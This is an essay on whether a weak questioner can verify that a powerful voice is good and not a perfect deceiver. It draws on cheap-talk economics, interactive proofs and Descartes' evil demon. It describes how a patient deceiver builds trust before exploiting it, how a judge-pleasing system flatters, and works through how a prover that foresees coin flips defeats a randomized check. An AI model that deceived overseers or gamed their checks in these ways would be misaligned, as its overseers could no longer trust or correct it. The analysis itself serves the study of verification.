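Economists have reached a similar result by considering what speakers want. They study cheap talk, meaning statements that speakers can make freely, whether or not they are true. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that is about to hire Sally for either a demanding job, which suits an able person, or an undemanding job, which suits a less able one. Sally knows how able she is, but the firm doesn't.

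If Sally would be bored in a job that was too easy and miserable in one that was too hard, the firm can just ask her whether she is able to do the demanding job. She has no reason to lie, since a mistake by the firm would hurt her too. But suppose the demanding job pays better and she wants it even if she can't do it. Then she will say she's able either way, so the firm learns nothing from her answer.

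Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that if every type of speaker prefers the same reaction from the listener, they will all send whichever message produces it. The listener must therefore react the same way whatever the speaker is like. The good being and the deceiver both want the questioner to conclude that they are good, so both will say whatever would lead her to that conclusion.

Talk becomes informative when different speakers want different reactions. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the paper that founded this field, that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can still communicate, but only vaguely. Wolitzky's (2024) calculation in *Lecture 4* can be applied to a builder and his client. Only the builder knows the right amount to spend on her roof, which could be anything up to £100,000, and he always wants her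 to spend £10,000 more.

If she believed any exact figure he gave, he would exaggerate. But he can credibly tell her whether the figure is above or below £30,000. She will aim for the middle of whichever range he names, £65,000 or £15,000. If the right figure is £25,000, he wants her to spend £35,000. This is closer to £15,000 than to £65,000, so he truthfully says "below". If he wanted her to overspend by £25,000 or more, she could learn nothing from what he said.

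The builder is sometimes honest because he doesn't want a small repair to turn into an enormous one. A similar difference between the good being and the deceiver is harder to find. Perhaps a good being would prefer that the questioner not trust it too much, and would tell her to check its advice elsewhere. But the deceiver would give the same warning if it made her more confident that the voice was good.

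Sobel's proof excludes speakers who don't care which reaction they get. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants a customer to buy either one. The seller earns the same from both, so he can truthfully say which is better. In one example, this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Likewise, a deceiver that doesn't care which of two bridges the questioner crosses might truthfully tell her which is safer. She would learn which bridge to take but not whether the speaker is good, since a good being would have said the same.

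Farrell and Rabin note that real people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. A stranger's claim "I'm honest" may therefore have a likelihood ratio a little above 1, because some dishonest people would be reluctant to say it. Nobody has comparable experience of deceivers with superhuman powers.

### Does a deceiver have to give itself away?

The third premise, that the deceiver wants to pass, may seem to conflict with its being a deceiver. If it behaves exactly like a good being forever, it gains nothing from the deception, and if it ever behaves differently, the questioner can catch it.

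Theories of reputation partly support this objection. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes how someone becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and when he benefits from exploiting that reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) observe that in models of this kind, one party usually builds trust first, then destroys it by exploiting it. In their own model, a spy avoids using what he knows for a while so that he appears ignorant, and his target becomes less careful.

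But exploitation comes after the test. A swindler who has behaved perfectly for ten years reveals himself on the day he empties the account, when it is too late for the evidence to help his victim. A deceiver might also want only to be believed good, in which case it would never need to do anything else once its victim believed it.

A deceiver can lie constantly without giving itself away if the questioner can't check what it says. Suppose an urn contains either three white balls for every black one or three black balls for every white one, and the questioner thinks both are equally likely. Out of her sight, a voice draws a ball a thousand times, puts it back each time and reports its colour. It says "white" about 750 times. An honest voice would say this if most of the balls were white, and a voice that always swapped the colours would say it if most were black. The reports are therefore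 equally probable from either voice, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

An impatient deceiver is easier to expose than a patient one. Suppose a trickster could steal £1,000 today, or wait a year and steal £1,500. If he values next year's money at half as much as today's, he will steal now, because the £1,500 is worth £750 to him. If he values it at nine tenths as much, he will wait, because it is worth £1,350. A long period of good behaviour is therefore evidence against someone being an impatient deceiver but not against their being a patient one, and an immortal deceiver could wait until even the questioner's grandchildren trusted it.

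### Statements that bind the speaker

The fourth premise is that the deceiver loses nothing by giving the answers a good being would give. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theories of communication between two extremes, those in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie and those in which they can lie without penalty. In the cases between these extremes, people can lie but face a penalty, such as a fine or a bad conscience.

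If the deceiver couldn't lie at all, a questioner could expose it with a single question, "Do you want me to believe anything false?" A good being that wanted no such thing would say no, but the deceiver would have to say yes or refuse to answer. Refusing would also expose it, because the good being would have no reason to refuse. Sobel (2007) describes the same process among speakers of many types. The best type reveals itself, then the next best does so to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and so on.

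A large enough penalty for lying would have a similar effect, as long as it fell on the deceiver and not on the good being. But the questioner needs evidence that the penalty exists. The voice may claim to be one of the spirits in stories that can't break an oath, but a deceiver that can break oaths could make the same claim just as easily.

Promises are more useful, because she can compare them with what happens. If the voice says that it will bring rain on Tuesday and Tuesday is dry, it has broken its word or overestimated its power. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a patient player who announces what he intends to do before he acts and can build a reputation for doing what he says. A good being would normally keep its promises, so a perfect deceiver will keep them too until it gains more by breaking one. If the deceiver had to give up something it cared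 about to keep a promise, the evidence would come from what it did rather than what it said.

### When a good being gives the wrong answer

The first premise is that the deceiver knows what a good being would say. An omniscient deceiver knows this by definition, and a lesser one doesn't need to share a good being's values to predict its answers. An undercover detective can learn to talk like a criminal without wanting to commit crimes.

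A more serious problem is that the questioner may not know what a good being would say. Suppose she believes it is always wrong to break a promise, and she asks the voice whether she should keep a particular one. A good being might see that keeping it would ruin somebody's life and tell her to break it. If she judges the answer by her own beliefs, the good being fails the test. It could also fail by telling her something false for her own good, as Chrysippus apparently thought god did.

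A deceiver that cares only about the marks a judge gives it will agree with her even when she is mistaken, like a system that has learned to say what its judge believes.

But she could detect a voice that always agreed with her if she could identify questions on which a good being would contradict her. She could recall past opinions she now recognises as mistakes and consider whether the voice challenged any of them at the time. This would expose a simple flatterer, but not a deceiver that challenged her as often as a good being would.

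### What her words leave her with

If the questioner was 90 per cent sure that the voice was good before she asked anything, she should still be 90 per cent sure afterwards, because it would have said the same things whether it was good or not, and if she began at 10 per cent, she should stay there. The argument gives her no reason to think that the voice is probably a deceiver.

Evidence from outside the conversation can still change a questioner's mind. Cicero's sceptic asks how someone who mistakes Publius for his twin Quintus can be sure that the man in front of him is Cotta and not a lookalike. Leitz discusses the philosopher Casey Perin's reply that one might know Cotta's mother and have her word that he is an only child. Leitz answers that a stranger might look enough like Cotta to be mistaken for him. Even so, the mother's word is a kind of evidence that looking more closely at Cotta's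 face could not provide.

In practice, the questioner won't know whether she is facing a good being, an imperfect deceiver or a perfect one. Suppose she gives a 50 per cent chance to a good being that never fails, 40 per cent to a deceiver that slips on one question in a hundred, and 10 per cent to a perfect deceiver. After 100 clean answers, the probability of goodness is about 67 per cent, and after 500 it is about 83 per cent. By then she has almost ruled out the imperfect deceiver, but the good being is still five times as likely as the perfect deceiver, as it was at the start. The probability of goodness therefore can't rise above five sixths, however many more questions she asks.

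## Can a weak questioner check an all-powerful being's claims?

A perfect deceiver can say anything about itself that a good being would say. But for some kinds of claims, the questioner can ask things that nobody could reliably answer if the claim were false, however much they knew. Computer scientists have found that far more claims can be checked this way than they first expected.

### Proof by conversation

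A mathematical proof is normally a text that anyone can read and check. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, proposed proofs that work as conversations. In these interactive proofs, a prover who may have unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that a claim is true. The checker has limited time and can toss coins to decide what to ask. In *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, Goldreich (2008) says the checker should distrust everything the prover tells her, because if she trusted it she wouldn't need a proof.

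An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that if the claim is true, some prover can convince the checker with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning that if the claim is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her. Textbooks often require a true claim to pass at least two thirds of the time and a false one at most a third. The checker can make both kinds of error as rare as she likes by repeating the test and going by the majority of results.

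The soundness of an interactive proof protects the questioner even from a deceiver that can reason without limit. Such a being could break most ciphers, which keep a secret only because working it out would take too long. An interactive proof still leaves a small chance of error, which is why Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, say that it may not be a proof in the strict mathematical sense.

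### Two socks

Suppose the questioner is colour-blind and has two socks that look the same to her. The voice says that one is red and the other green. She can test this with a method like the one *Complexity Theory* (Křetínský, 2019) describes for a blind checker.

1. She shows the voice the socks, one in each hand.
2. She turns away and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps the socks, and if it lands tails, she leaves them where they are.
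3. She shows the voice the socks again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the socks are different colours, the voice can always see whether she swapped them. If they are identical, they look the same either way, so it can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

This is strong evidence even for someone who begins with serious doubts. If she thought there was only one chance in a thousand that the socks differed, 20 correct answers should make her about 99.9 per cent sure that they do. But the test shows only that the voice can tell the socks apart, not that they differ in colour. If both are red but one has a loose thread, the voice could pass by looking for the thread.

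A wrong answer proves less than a right one, as with the factoring test. Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand point out in *Verification in ML* (2026) that when a checker rejects a claim, she has shown only that the prover failed to convince her, and the claim may still be true.

The coin is essential because if she swapped the socks every second time, the voice could learn the pattern and pass without seeing any difference. *Permanent and Interactive Proofs* (Rao, 2023) gives a more general reason for using random questions. If the prover can predict the whole conversation, it can write it down in advance and hand it over, so the checker can establish no more by talking to the prover than by reading the transcript.

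### Two road networks

The sock test also has a mathematical version, which uses graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, like a map of towns and roads. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points in one can turn it into the other. Only the connections between points matter, not where the points are drawn.

If two graphs are isomorphic, the voice can prove it by listing which town in one corresponds to which in the other. Proving that they aren't isomorphic is harder. The obvious way is to rule out every renaming, and 30 towns have about 2.65 × 10³² of them. Sometimes a shortcut works, such as showing that one graph has more roads, but nobody knows whether a short written proof always exists.

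The questioner can instead toss a coin to choose one of the graphs, rename its towns at random, and show the voice the resulting list of roads. She then asks which graph the list came from.

For example, suppose one graph is a ring of six towns and the other is two separate rings of three. Both have six roads, with two at each town. She shows the voice the roads A–D, B–F, C–E, A–E, B–D and C–F. These lead from A through D, B, F, C and E and back to A, so the list came from the ring of six.

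In this case the questioner could see the difference for herself. With hundreds of towns she might not be able to, but the method would still work. If the graphs aren't isomorphic, the voice can always tell which one she used. If they are, either is equally likely to have produced the list she shows it, so the voice has to guess, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is again 1 in 1,048,576.

### How much can she check this way?

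Researchers originally thought that interactive proofs could establish only slightly more than written ones. According to Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2007), this changed after Noam Nisan emailed some colleagues a result about proofs with more than one prover in late 1989. Several groups began working on the problem, and Adi Shamir soon found exactly how much a checker can verify with a single prover.

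Shamir (1992) proves in *IP = PSPACE* that the problems with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those a computer can solve in polynomial space (PSPACE). "Polynomial" means that the memory required grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. The computer can take as long as it needs, but the checker must work in polynomial time.

PSPACE includes the question of who wins certain board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Stones never move, so a game on a board of 121 cells lasts at most 121 moves. A program can find out who should win from any position by playing out every possible continuation and erasing each one before trying the next. It needs little memory because it only has to remember the line of play it is examining. But there are about 10²⁰⁰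 orders in which to fill an empty board, so the program could take far longer than the age of the universe.

Suppose the voice says that Black can force a win from some position. The questioner could play White against it, but losing would prove the claim only if she had played perfectly. Shamir's theorem shows that she can use random questions instead. *IP = PSPACE* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) explains that a checker who asks random questions can decide as much as a clever opponent can.

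The theorem also limits what an honest being can prove to her. An omniscient being would know, for any computer program, whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no computer can answer this for every program, so the problem lies outside PSPACE. An honest being could therefore know all the answers and still have no general way to convince her of them in such a conversation.

### Why random numbers catch false claims

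Shamir's proof builds on a way of turning a logical claim into a polynomial, an expression made by adding and multiplying numbers and variables. The checker then tests the polynomial at random points.

Suppose a host is deciding which of Ann, Bob and Cal to invite. At least one of Ann and Bob must come, and Ann won't come without Cal. Four guest lists are possible: Bob alone, Bob and Cal, Ann and Cal, or all three. The voice falsely says there are five.

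Let *a* be 1 if Ann comes and 0 if she doesn't, and use *b* and *c* in the same way for Bob and Cal. The polynomial

(*a* + *b* − *ab*)(1 − *a* + *ac*)

equals 1 for every guest list that follows both rules and 0 for every list that doesn't. Adding up its values for all eight combinations of guests therefore gives the number of acceptable lists. The polynomial also has a value when *a* is 10, although nobody can invite ten Anns. The questioner can use such values to catch the voice without adding up all eight herself.

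1. She asks the voice to add up the polynomial over the four choices for Bob and Cal, leaving *a* as a variable. The correct answer is 2 + *a* − *a*². This is 2 when *a* is 0 and 2 when *a* is 1, which makes 4 in total. The voice has claimed 5, so it has to give a false answer, such as 2 + 2*a* − *a*².
2. She picks a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, say 10, and puts it in place of *a*. The voice's expression gives −78, but the correct one gives −88. The voice now has to defend −78.
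3. She asks for the sum over Cal's two choices when *a* is 10, with *b* as a variable. The correct answer is −80 + 72*b*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to −88. The voice needs −78, so it says −75 + 72*b*. She picks 4 for *b*, which gives 213 instead of the correct 208.
4. She asks for the polynomial itself when *a* is 10 and *b* is 4. The correct answer is 234 − 260*c*, but the voice needs the values at 0 and 1 to add up to 213, so it says 239 − 265*c*. She picks 3 for *c*, which gives −556.
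5. She puts 10, 4 and 3 into the original polynomial. The result is −26 × 21, or −546, so she knows that the voice has lied.

The voice could escape detection only if one of its false expressions matched the correct one at the number she picked. Two different expressions with no power higher than a square can match at two values at most, and two different straight lines can match at only one. She can see from the original polynomial which powers are possible and reject anything higher. The voice's chance of escaping is therefore at most 2 in 1,000 for Ann's number and 1 in 1,000 for each of the others, or 4 in 1,000 in total.

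With three guests, it would be easier for the questioner to check all eight combinations herself. With 100 guests, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, but she would need only 100 rounds of questions. The full method keeps the numbers manageable by using remainders after division by a large prime.

Checking a claim about a board game takes an extra step, because the claim is that Black has a move such that, whatever White replies, Black has another good move, and so on. The proof represents "Black has a move" by adding and "whatever White replies" by multiplying. Repeated multiplication would make the expressions too long to send, so the proof also needs a way to keep them short.

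### What if the being can foresee or control the coins?

Complexity theorists classify provers by what the provers know about the checker's coin flips. The table matches their results to this report's grades of power. The match is an inference from the definitions, since the theorists don't discuss deceivers of these grades.

| Grade | What the being can do | What the questioner can still check | Does the sock test work? |
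|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasons without limit but can't foresee her coins | PSPACE, including who wins from a position in Hex | Yes, if the being can't see the coin |
| 2 | Foresees her coins | AM, including whether two graphs are different | No |
| 3 | Fixes her coins | NP, the claims with a short written proof that is easy to check | No |
| 4 | Alters her memory and reasoning | Nothing for certain | No |

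At grade 1, the being can't foresee the coins, but it may be able to see them once they have landed, even if the questioner hides them. The sock test would then fail, because the being would know whether she had swapped the socks. The test with the guest lists would still work, because the voice commits itself to an expression before she picks 10, so she can tell it her pick. Arora and Barak compare this kind of prover to Merlin, who can't predict the coins King Arthur will toss but can see any that he has tossed. Shamir's theorem holds even if she shows the voice each coin as soon as it lands, so she can still check its answers to any problem in PSPACE.

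A being at grade 2 could cheat in the test with the guest lists. If it knew she would pick 10, it could give the expression 12 − 20*a* + *a*². This is 12 when *a* is 0 and −7 when *a* is 1, which add up to 5, as it claimed. When *a* is 10, it is −88, the same as the correct expression. The being could then answer every later question truthfully, and she would accept that there were five guest lists.

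A being that foresees every coin toss before its first answer is in the same position as a prover who hears all the results at the start. AM, named after Arthur and Merlin, is the class of problems that a checker can verify with such a prover. She tosses her coins and announces them, the prover replies once, and she checks the reply without tossing any more. A test of this kind is just as sound against a being with foresight, because the prover already knows all the coins when it replies. Conversely, any test that is sound against such a being can take this form, because the checker can announce all her coins at once and have the being write out its side of the conversation.

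AM still includes the claim that two graphs aren't isomorphic. A method by Goldwasser and Sipser establishes this by counting. Suppose each graph has ten towns and no symmetries. Renaming the towns of either graph then gives 3,628,800 different lists of roads. If the graphs are isomorphic, they produce the same lists, so the total is 3,628,800. If they aren't, they have no lists in common, so the total is 7,257,600. The voice has to convince her that the larger number is correct.

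Although she can't count the lists, she can test how common they are. A random rule assigns every conceivable list to one of many pigeonholes. She picks a pigeonhole at random and asks the voice for a list that belongs there and comes from one of the two graphs, along with the renaming that produced it. The more such lists there are, the more likely it is that the pigeonhole contains at least one. If it contains none, the voice can't produce one, even with foresight.

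It is hard to reliably distinguish a set from one only twice as large, so she asks for sequences of lists instead. If the graphs are different, there are 2,048 times as many sequences of eleven lists as there would be if they were the same. Arora and Kingsford show in *Interactive Proofs* that when the larger set is at least a thousand times as large as the smaller, she can choose the number of pigeonholes so that a truthful voice passes at least 80 per cent of the time and a lying one at most 10 per cent. If she runs the test 20 times and requires at least 11 passes, a truthful voice will succeed more than 99 per cent of the time and a lying one less than once in a million. A small change to the method handles symmetrical graphs.

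She should choose the graphs herself, though. If the voice chooses them, it can use the coin flips it foresees to look for an isomorphic pair that will pass by luck. She could also prevent this by running the test enough times that probably no isomorphic pair of that size would pass.

AM is probably much smaller than PSPACE. *Interactive Proof Systems* (Antonopoulos, 2012) describes AM as close to NP, the class of claims with short written proofs. Nobody knows how to check a claim about who wins at Hex when the being making the claim has foresight. Most complexity theorists would expect this to be impossible for large boards, though they haven't proved it.

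At grade 3, the being can make the coins land however it likes. In the sock test, it could make every toss come up heads and say "swapped" each time. A small chance of error is no longer acceptable, because the being would choose the sequence of tosses that caused it. A safe test must reject a false claim for every possible sequence.

A test that never accepts a false claim gives the questioner no advantage over reading a written proof. At least one possible conversation, including the coin tosses, ends with her accepting the claim if it is true, and none does if it is false. A record of such a conversation is therefore a proof, which the voice could write down for her to check. She can still verify that two graphs are isomorphic by checking a list of matching towns, or confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them.

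Even this may be too optimistic, because a being at grade 3 controls outward evidence as well as chance. It could tamper with her computer or change a digit on the page while she was multiplying, so she could be sure only of proofs short enough to check in her head. But if she also made her random choices in her head, the being would foresee them but couldn't fix them directly, so she might be able to check somewhat more than NP. However, people are bad at choosing randomly, and the being could influence her choices by controlling what she saw beforehand.

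At grade 4, the being could make the questioner remember a failed test as a success, or make a bad proof seem convincing to her. None of these theorems would apply, because they all assume that the checker follows her procedure correctly.

### Two provers in separate rooms

The questioner can check even more if she has two provers who can't foresee her questions and she can keep them apart, as Daniel did with the elders who accused Susanna. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand, but neither can find out what she asks the other. Arora and Barak report that she can then verify any claim in a class called NEXP, which includes claims whose written proofs are exponentially long. NEXP is probably larger than PSPACE.

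Suppose a proof fills a book with 10³⁰ lines, too many for the questioner to read. She could ask a single voice for a few lines at random and check whether they fit together, but this wouldn't show that the book exists, because the voice could invent each line to fit the ones it had already given her.

With two provers, she can ask the first for ten lines and the second for one of those ten, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know which other nine lines she asked for, so it can't adjust its answer to fit them. If both provers always give lines from a book they agreed on earlier, their answers will match. If the first changes one line in each set of ten, she has a one in ten chance each time of asking the second for that line and finding a mismatch. The chance that she finds no mismatch in 100 sets is about 1 in 38,000.

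This makes the provers behave as if they were reading from a fixed book, but the book could still contain a mistake in a place she never checks. The provers must therefore write the proof in a special form in which any proof of a false claim has errors in many places, so a few random checks are likely to find one.

Questioning two provers in separate rooms works only if neither knows what the questioner asked the other, so it fails if one all-knowing being speaks in both rooms. It also fails with two separate all-knowing beings, because each would know what she had asked the other without a message. If they could foresee her questions, they could even agree on every answer before she separated them.

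### Why "I am good" is different

These methods prove what Goldreich calls "mundane theorems", such as the claim that no combination of guests satisfies a certain set of rules. They are formal statements, meaning that fixed rules determine exactly what would make them true. "I am good" isn't one, and the argument about the perfect deceiver shows that no conversation can be both a complete and a sound test of it. If a good being would pass a test at least two thirds of the time, a perfect deceiver would too, because it would give the same answers just as often. But a sound test would let the deceiver pass at most a third of the time.

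The deceiver has an advantage here that it doesn't have in the sock test, because it knows what a good being would say even if it isn't good itself. In the sock test, it lacks the information it needs to answer correctly if the socks are identical.

The questioner might try to replace "I am good" with a more precise claim. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a similar task in machine learning, where a client wants to check a model from a company she doesn't fully trust. She might check its accuracy, which they define as performing well on average on some benchmark, or its safety, which they describe as a broader concept. Before anyone can prove that a model is safe, someone has to define exactly what counts as safe.

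Suppose the questioner settled on a precise condition, such as that the voice never make a false statement to her. The voice could describe a procedure for choosing its answers and prove that the procedure never produces a false statement, provided that claim were one she could check. The proof would not show her that the voice was following the procedure.

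## What can be known if the deceiver can alter the questioner's mind?

A being at grade 4 on this report's scale can alter the questioner's memory and reasoning, and so defeat every test described so far. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes asks what he could still know if an all-powerful being had made him so that he was always deceived.

### From the senses to arithmetic

Descartes wanted foundations for the sciences that nobody could ever have a reason to doubt, so he set aside every belief he could find any reason to doubt, even if it was probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997) quotes his comparison of this method to sorting a basket of apples, some of which may be rotten. The safest course is to tip them all out and put back only the sound ones.

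He begins with the senses, which sometimes mislead him about things that are small or far away. That gives him little reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in his dressing gown. But he has often been just as sure of this while asleep in bed, so he may be dreaming now. What he calls waking may also have no more connection with outside objects than his dreams have, in which case there may be no outside world at all.

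Arithmetic seems certain even if Descartes is dreaming, because two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. He then considers the all-powerful God he has long believed in. Such a God could have made him believe in an earth and a sky that don't exist, and go wrong every time he adds two and three. Descartes can't yet appeal to God's goodness to rule out that he is always mistaken, because God evidently allows him to make some mistakes. Finally, he decides to imagine an evil demon of the utmost power and cunning that devotes all its energy to deceiving him.

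Someone could be wrong about the sum of two and three in two ways. First, the sum itself might depend on God. As Leitz explains, Descartes told his friend Marin Mersenne in 1630 that God lays down the truths of mathematics as a king lays down laws, and was free to make it false that all the radii of a circle are equal. Second, the sum might be fixed but the person's ability to add might be faulty. A being at grade 4 needs only the second, because it can give someone the feeling of having understood when their answer is wrong, without changing arithmetic.

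According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes can't doubt that two and three make five while he is attending to the sum. The doubt arises when he turns his attention away and wonders whether his mind works properly. This doubt doesn't require a deceiver, since Descartes says that the less powerful his maker was, the more likely it is that Descartes himself is so imperfect that he is always wrong.

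### Gods and demons before Descartes

Leitz traces the deceiving God to medieval arguments about divine power. Theologians distinguished God's absolute power, or what he could do considered apart from his will, from what he can do given what he has willed. After the bishop of Paris condemned a list of teachings in 1277, a philosopher risked serious trouble by denying that God could directly produce any effect that a created thing produces. William of Ockham argued in the fourteenth century that, since a tree can cause a man to see it, God could by his absolute power destroy the tree and keep the man's perception going.

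Leitz finds that these philosophers used the idea to attack each other's theories of knowledge, not to show that people know nothing. Nicholas of Autrecourt, who taught in Paris, used it against Bernard of Arezzo, who accepted that God could make people see things that don't exist. Autrecourt told Bernard that he therefore couldn't be certain whether he had a head or a beard, whether there was a pope, or even whether he was seeing anything. He asked how Bernard could tell an experience with natural causes from one God had produced. Autrecourt thought Bernard would have to know every natural cause to do so.

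William Crathorn, at Oxford, gave an answer much like the one Descartes gave three centuries later. He said reason alone shows that God does nothing supernatural to lead people into error. But Crathorn also believed that a consecrated wafer is the body of Christ, although it looks exactly like bread. Leitz points out that God would then seem to be deceiving any pagan who looks at it.

Demons were thought to have more limited powers. According to Thomas Aquinas, they deceive people by manipulating vapours in the body, which can cause hallucinations but can't make anyone wrong about mathematics. Leitz argues that Descartes's demon has the same limits and is therefore a weaker deceiver than his God. Descartes says the demon may have faked the sky, colours, sounds and Descartes's own hands, but he doesn't mention sums. When he returns in the Third Meditation to the doubt that two and three make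 five, he again supposes that a God might be deceiving him.

The scholar Gary Hatfield thinks that Descartes simply didn't repeat the point about mathematics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the God and the demon as a single hypothesis. The omission may suggest that the demon can't interfere with a sum, but then "utmost power" would be an odd way to describe it.

The questioner would be much better off with a weaker deceiver that could fake her sensations but not affect her reasoning. She could still rely on proofs short enough to follow in her head, such as Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. If the deceiver could also alter her memory, she would have to grasp the whole proof at once, because she might misremember the first step by the time she reached the last.

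### "I exist"

Descartes finds one belief that even the most powerful deceiver can't make false. He must exist to be deceived, and the deceiver can never make him nothing while he thinks he is something.

The exact wording matters. "I was thinking last Tuesday, so I existed then" relies on a memory that the deceiver may have planted. "I am walking, so I exist" is also unsafe, because the speaker may not have legs. "It seems to me that I am walking, so I exist" is safe. Bertrand Russell objected that even the word "I" assumes too much, and that Descartes was entitled only to "there are thoughts".

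The questioner can use the same argument to establish that she exists. She can also be sure that she seems to hear a voice calling itself good. But both things would be true whether the voice was good, deceitful or imaginary, so they give her no evidence about it. She can't even be sure that she has asked it more than one question, because her memories of the others may be false.

### A proof that God is no deceiver

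Descartes tries to escape the deceiver by proving that a perfect God exists, not by questioning the deceiver. If he questioned it, he would have to judge its answers with a mind it might be interfering with. *The Cartesian evil demon and the impossibility of the monstrous lie* (González, 2021) discusses the proof, which runs roughly as follows.

1. I have an idea of God, an infinite and perfect being.
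2. Something must have caused this idea, because nothing comes from nothing.
3. The cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the thing the idea represents.
4. I am finite, so neither I nor any other finite thing could have caused my idea of an infinite being.
5. An infinite and perfect being must therefore have caused it, and that being is God.

Descartes adds that deception always depends on some defect, so a perfect God doesn't deceive. To explain why people still make mistakes, he says that they use their free will to judge things they don't properly understand, which is their own fault. But they can't help believing what they perceive "clearly and distinctly", meaning what they grasp attentively and without confusion. If such a belief were false, God would be to blame. Descartes concludes that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true.

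González uses the same principles to argue that the demon couldn't tell the "monstrous lie" of making people believe in God when there is no God. He reasons that a liar is imperfect, and that an imperfect being couldn't be the source of the idea of a perfect one.

Both arguments depend on the third step, which Leitz calls dubious. David Hume later suggested that people form the idea of God by imagining human qualities, such as wisdom and goodness, without limit. A finite mind seems able to do this, since a child can understand that the whole numbers never end without having encountered an infinite thing.

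Even a sound proof wouldn't show the questioner that the voice belonged to God. God's honesty wouldn't guarantee her belief that the voice is good either, since she doesn't perceive this clearly and distinctly. Descartes would advise her to withhold judgement. If she trusted the voice and it betrayed her, he would say the error was hers, not God's.

### Did Descartes argue in a circle?

In a famous objection, which Descartes published with the first edition of the *Meditations*, the theologian Antoine Arnauld argued that Descartes's reasoning was circular. Descartes is sure that God exists only because he clearly and distinctly perceives it, but he is sure that clear and distinct perceptions are true only because God exists.

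In his reply, Descartes distinguished what he clearly perceives now from what he remembers clearly perceiving before. He needs God's guarantee only for what he remembers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides most scholarly defences of his argument into two groups.

In the first group, some truths are never open to doubt, including "I exist" and the premises of the proof of God. Descartes can therefore use those premises before showing that clear and distinct perceptions in general are true. But one premise is a principle about the causes of ideas, and it is hard to see why that principle should be safer from doubt than "two and three make five", which he does doubt.

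In the second group, he can doubt everything, even "I exist", once he stops attending to it. He accepts each step of the proof because he can't help believing it while he perceives it clearly, so he doesn't have to assume that clear perceptions are always true. But when he later thinks about something else, he can doubt the proof too. The encyclopedia compares him to Sisyphus, whose boulder rolled back down the hill each time he had nearly got it to the top.

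To solve this problem, Lex Newman and Alan Nelson argue that Descartes expects anyone who thinks about God long enough will see his existence as directly as they see that two is an even number. They would then find the idea of a deceiving God incoherent, so the doubt could never return.

These defences may clear Descartes of arguing in a circle, but they don't protect the questioner from a being at grade 4. It could make God's existence and its own goodness seem self-evident to her, whether or not God existed or it was good. Descartes sometimes writes as though nobody could reasonably want more than an unshakeable conviction, but a deceiver that could alter her mind could give her one.

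### Does an undetectable deception matter?

Descartes called the doubt raised by such a deceiver slight, since he had no reason to believe in a deceiving God, and said that a man who starved himself for fear that his food was poisoned would rightly be considered insane. The questioner has more reason to take the possibility seriously, because she has met a being with extraordinary powers. Some philosophers, however, deny that such a large-scale illusion would be a deception.

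The American philosopher O. K. Bouwsma told two stories about this in *Descartes' Evil Genius* (1949). In the first, the demon turns everything into paper, and a man called Tom soon discovers the trick by examining some flowers. In the second, the demon destroys everything but gives Tom exactly the experiences he would have had anyway. When it tells him that his flowers are an illusion, he can't find anything wrong with them. Bouwsma says that the demon can call them an illusion only because it has a sense that Tom lacks. As Tom uses the word, an illusion is something a person could in principle detect, as he detected the paper, so in that sense he isn't deceived.

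This argument ties a word's meaning closely to how its users could check whether it applies, and many philosophers reject that connection. The argument also fits some cases badly. If Tom were a brain in a vat, the scientists could see with ordinary eyes that there were no flowers in the laboratory.

David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003). He argues that a person who has spent her whole life in a computer simulation still has mostly true beliefs. Her world contains tables, but they are ultimately made of computation. If she found this out, she would learn something surprising about what tables are made of, as people did when physicists told them that solid objects are mostly empty space. Chalmers says much the same about a world that a demon sustains in its own mind.

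He accepts some limits to this. Someone who entered the simulation only recently would have many false beliefs about her surroundings, because her words would still refer to things in the world she came from. She would also be wrong about the people she met if they had no minds.

Neither argument helps with a being that lies about its intentions. People don't need an extra sense to know their own intentions. A man who marries for money knows why he did it, and he has deceived his wife even if she dies without finding out. The voice would likewise know its own plans, and the questioner might discover them when it carried them out.

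Chalmers's argument works for tables because something that does everything a table does is arguably a table, whatever it is made of. But a voice that does everything a kind voice would do may still be waiting for a chance to harm her. The argument also fails for false memories. If the voice makes her remember that it saved her from drowning last summer when it didn't, her belief is false even if her whole world is a simulation.

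### Could a good being implant certainty?

A good being with power over the questioner's mind could make her certain that it was good. Philosophers of religion have debated a similar idea, called self-authenticating experience. Robert Oakes, who defended its possibility in the 1970s, roughly meant a genuine experience of God that guarantees the person having it could never be justified in doubting it. The idea has some appeal, because it would be strange if an all-powerful God had no way to let people know who he was.

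C. B. Martin had criticised claims of this kind in 1952. A person who says that her experience of God can't be mistaken, and who won't let any further test count against it, seems to be describing only her own state of mind. "I feel certain that God is here" may be beyond doubt, but it could be true even if God were not there.

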